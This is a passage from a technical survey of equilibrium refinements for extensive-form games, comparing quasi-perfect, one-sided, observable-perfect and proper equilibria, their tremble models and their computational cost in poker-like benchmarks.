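*Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina and Ling, 2019) provides a general tool that supports the same conclusion. It builds regret minimizers for a "scaled extension" of two convex sets, in which a point of the first set determines how much the second one shrinks. Farina and Ling developed the tool for correlated equilibria, where a mediator recommends moves to the players, but the factor p − nℓ scales the second set in the same way here.

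The larger obstacle is probably accuracy. With action-level trembles of 0.01, an opponent who has played three correct moves makes a mistake on the fourth with probability at least 0.01. The QPE's rule guarantees that mistake a weight of only 10⁻⁸, because the minimum depends on the sequence's length, not on how many mistakes it contains. If nothing else makes the position rare, reducing the avoidable regret after the mistake to 0.01 would require a gap of about 10⁻¹⁰ in the perturbed game, compared with 10⁻⁴ for action-level trembles. A run that stops earlier may leave late decisions nearly as arbitrary as in a Nash equilibrium.

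The later iterative methods of Bernasconi and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues are also designed to find an EFPE. Van Damme showed in 1984 that every normal-form proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect, so the path-following method in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* does lead to a QPE, though each step takes a lot of computation.

### When only the opponent errs

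A program that never makes mistakes can be modeled without trembles. Farina and Sandholm call such a program the machine player and its opponent the imperfect player. In their perturbed games, the imperfect player must give each sequence at least the minimum weight used for QPE, while the machine player may use any strategy. A one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of these games' equilibria as the minimum weights go to zero. Every two-player zero-sum game has one, and it is always a Nash equilibrium.

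In the extended Out/In game, the machine plays In because G earns slightly more than 1 against an opponent who sometimes overpays. In the original game, "Out, and B after In" is also acceptable, because the machine never plays In by accident and its plan after In is therefore irrelevant.

One-sided trembles also simplify the linear program for the machine's strategy. The tremble appears only in the objective, so the feasible set doesn't change as the tremble shrinks. A solver can therefore start each round from the previous basis, and the test for a stable basis only has to check optimality. The times below are for finding player 1's strategy.

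| Game | Leaves | One-sided QPE | QPE | EFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 14,000 | 5.5 s | 26 s | 56 s |
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 99,000 | 8.4 s | 43 s | 96 s |
| Liar's dice | 147,000 | 27 s | 2.3 min | 11 min |
| Libratus endgame, fewer bet sizes | 21.6 million | 20 min | failed | failed |

The solver became numerically unstable in the two failed runs. It found a QPE of the endgame for player 2 in 12 minutes, but no EFPE. Farina and Sandholm consider this endgame the upper limit for refinement. A user who wants a strategy for both seats has to solve two programs, with the machine in a different seat each time.

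The one-sided idea is easy to combine with the 2017 methods. Only the opponent's strategy set needs trembles, so the machine can run ordinary CFR+ while the opponent runs the perturbed version. Even with action-level trembles, the machine's exact solution is a best response to an opponent who plays every action with positive probability, and no such response is weakly dominated. Mertens's objection therefore does not apply to the machine, whatever the size of the trembles. The machine also avoids the loss from its own forced mistakes, which kept regret high in the Leduc experiments. Farina and Sandholm leave the one-sided version of the EFPE to future work.

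Kubíček and colleagues come close to this design in subgame solving, where only the opponent's decision whether to enter the subgame has a tremble. This is the opponent's first decision in the gadget game, so the parent weight is 1 and a bound on the action is also a bound on the sequence. EFPE and QPE can differ only when a player moves at least twice on a path.

One-sided trembles, in which only the opponent trembles, are safe only in zero-sum games. Suppose the machine can end a game, which gives it 0 and its opponent 2, or continue, after which the opponent chooses between 1 for both and −1 for both. The opponent can deter the machine from continuing by threatening to choose −1. If the machine trembled, it would sometimes continue by mistake, and the opponent would then do better by choosing 1. Without those trembles, the opponent never has to carry out the threat, so the equilibrium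 in which the machine ends the game and gets 0 remains.

### Mistakes that an opponent can see

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, also by Ganzfried, narrows the trembles further. When the opponent makes a bet that no equilibrium includes, the player has learned that the opponent sometimes makes this bet. The player has learned nothing about other mistakes, and Ganzfried argues that the player should assume the opponent is otherwise as rational as possible. In the basic version, player 1 sees a private card and acts, and player 2 sees the action and replies. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* adds a single constraint after player 2 has observed action a:

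the sum over player 1's cards of the probability of a with that card ≥ ε.

The solution is the limit of equilibria under this constraint as ε goes to zero. The constraint mainly affects player 2's beliefs. In the earlier example with two equally likely hands, a mistaken bet loses 0.02 with the first hand and 5 with the second. Uniform trembles leave the hands equally likely after a bet. Under the single constraint, player 1 chooses which hand to bet by mistake and picks the first because it loses less, so player 2 assigns all the probability to that hand, provided that player 2's new reply doesn't reverse the order of the losses.

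The strategy depends on the observed action, so a program computes it during play and recomputes it after each new observation. Each computed strategy is guaranteed to be part of a Nash equilibrium of the full game, which is not true of unsafe subgame solving. The computation resembles the one for the one-sided QPE but replaces the minimum weights with one linear inequality. In a simplified no-limit poker game, the method selects a single equilibrium, while the EFPE, the QPE and the one-sided QPE each allow a continuum of equilibria.

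Whether this assumption is better than uniform trembles depends on the opponent. It fits a strong player who misjudges a close decision, but not a beginner, who may well bet the second hand. Against a beginner, a reply that treats a bet as proof of the first hand could lose money.

The constraint sums probabilities from several information sets, so the 2017 corner construction can't handle it. The multiplier method of Davis and colleagues could add a bonus to player 1's payoff for action a and raise the bonus until the sum reached ε, but its approximation error could again be large enough to remove the tremble.

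### Ranking mistakes by cost

All the trembles so far either treat slight and serious mistakes alike or let the opponent choose between them. In 1978 Myerson proposed that players should make worse mistakes less often. In an ε-proper strategy, every choice has positive probability, and if one choice earns less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero.

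In a game with several moves, the result depends on what the players rank. The normal-form version ranks complete plans. In the original Out/In game, the four plans are Out with G, Out with B, In with G, and In with B, and their payoffs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Ganzfried assigns them probabilities proportional to ε, ε, 1 and ε². Only the last plan is worse, and its probability is small enough to satisfy the condition. In the limit, the player chooses In with G.

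The local version, the extensive-form proper equilibrium, ranks the actions at each information set while holding all other behavior fixed, including the player's own later trembles. It therefore selects Out, as an EFPE does. Ganzfried acknowledges that it shares the EFPE's known difficulties with dominated strategies.

The local version has an important advantage for iterative methods because, in sequence form, all the bounds that rank the actions at an information set scale with the parent's weight. A player can therefore change an earlier probability without changing anything after it. Hansen and Lund's quasi-proper equilibrium instead uses minimum weights that are fixed powers of ε at each depth, as the QPE does.

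CFR should therefore be able to handle the local version, although Ganzfried's algorithm is exact and does not use regret. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that regret can still be split across decision points when the choices at each point form any convex set, and the corner method of 2017 is a regret minimizer for such a set. With three actions, as in limit poker, the set has six corners, one for each order of the actions, instead of three. The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of corners, so it rises by a factor of about 1.4.

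With 20 actions there are too many orders for a program to store a regret for each. It could instead take gradient steps and project back onto the permitted set, which requires little more than sorting the actions. Sorting is impractical for complete plans because there are exponentially many of them, so Zhang and colleagues rank coordinates.

Ranking the actions would itself slow an iterative method. With four actions and ε = 0.01, the worst action has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. Positions that follow an opponent's worst blunder are often the most profitable, but a run with a small positive gap would learn how to play them last. Reducing the avoidable regret there to 0.01 would take a gap of about 10⁻⁸, the same as after three separate mistakes under uniform trembles.
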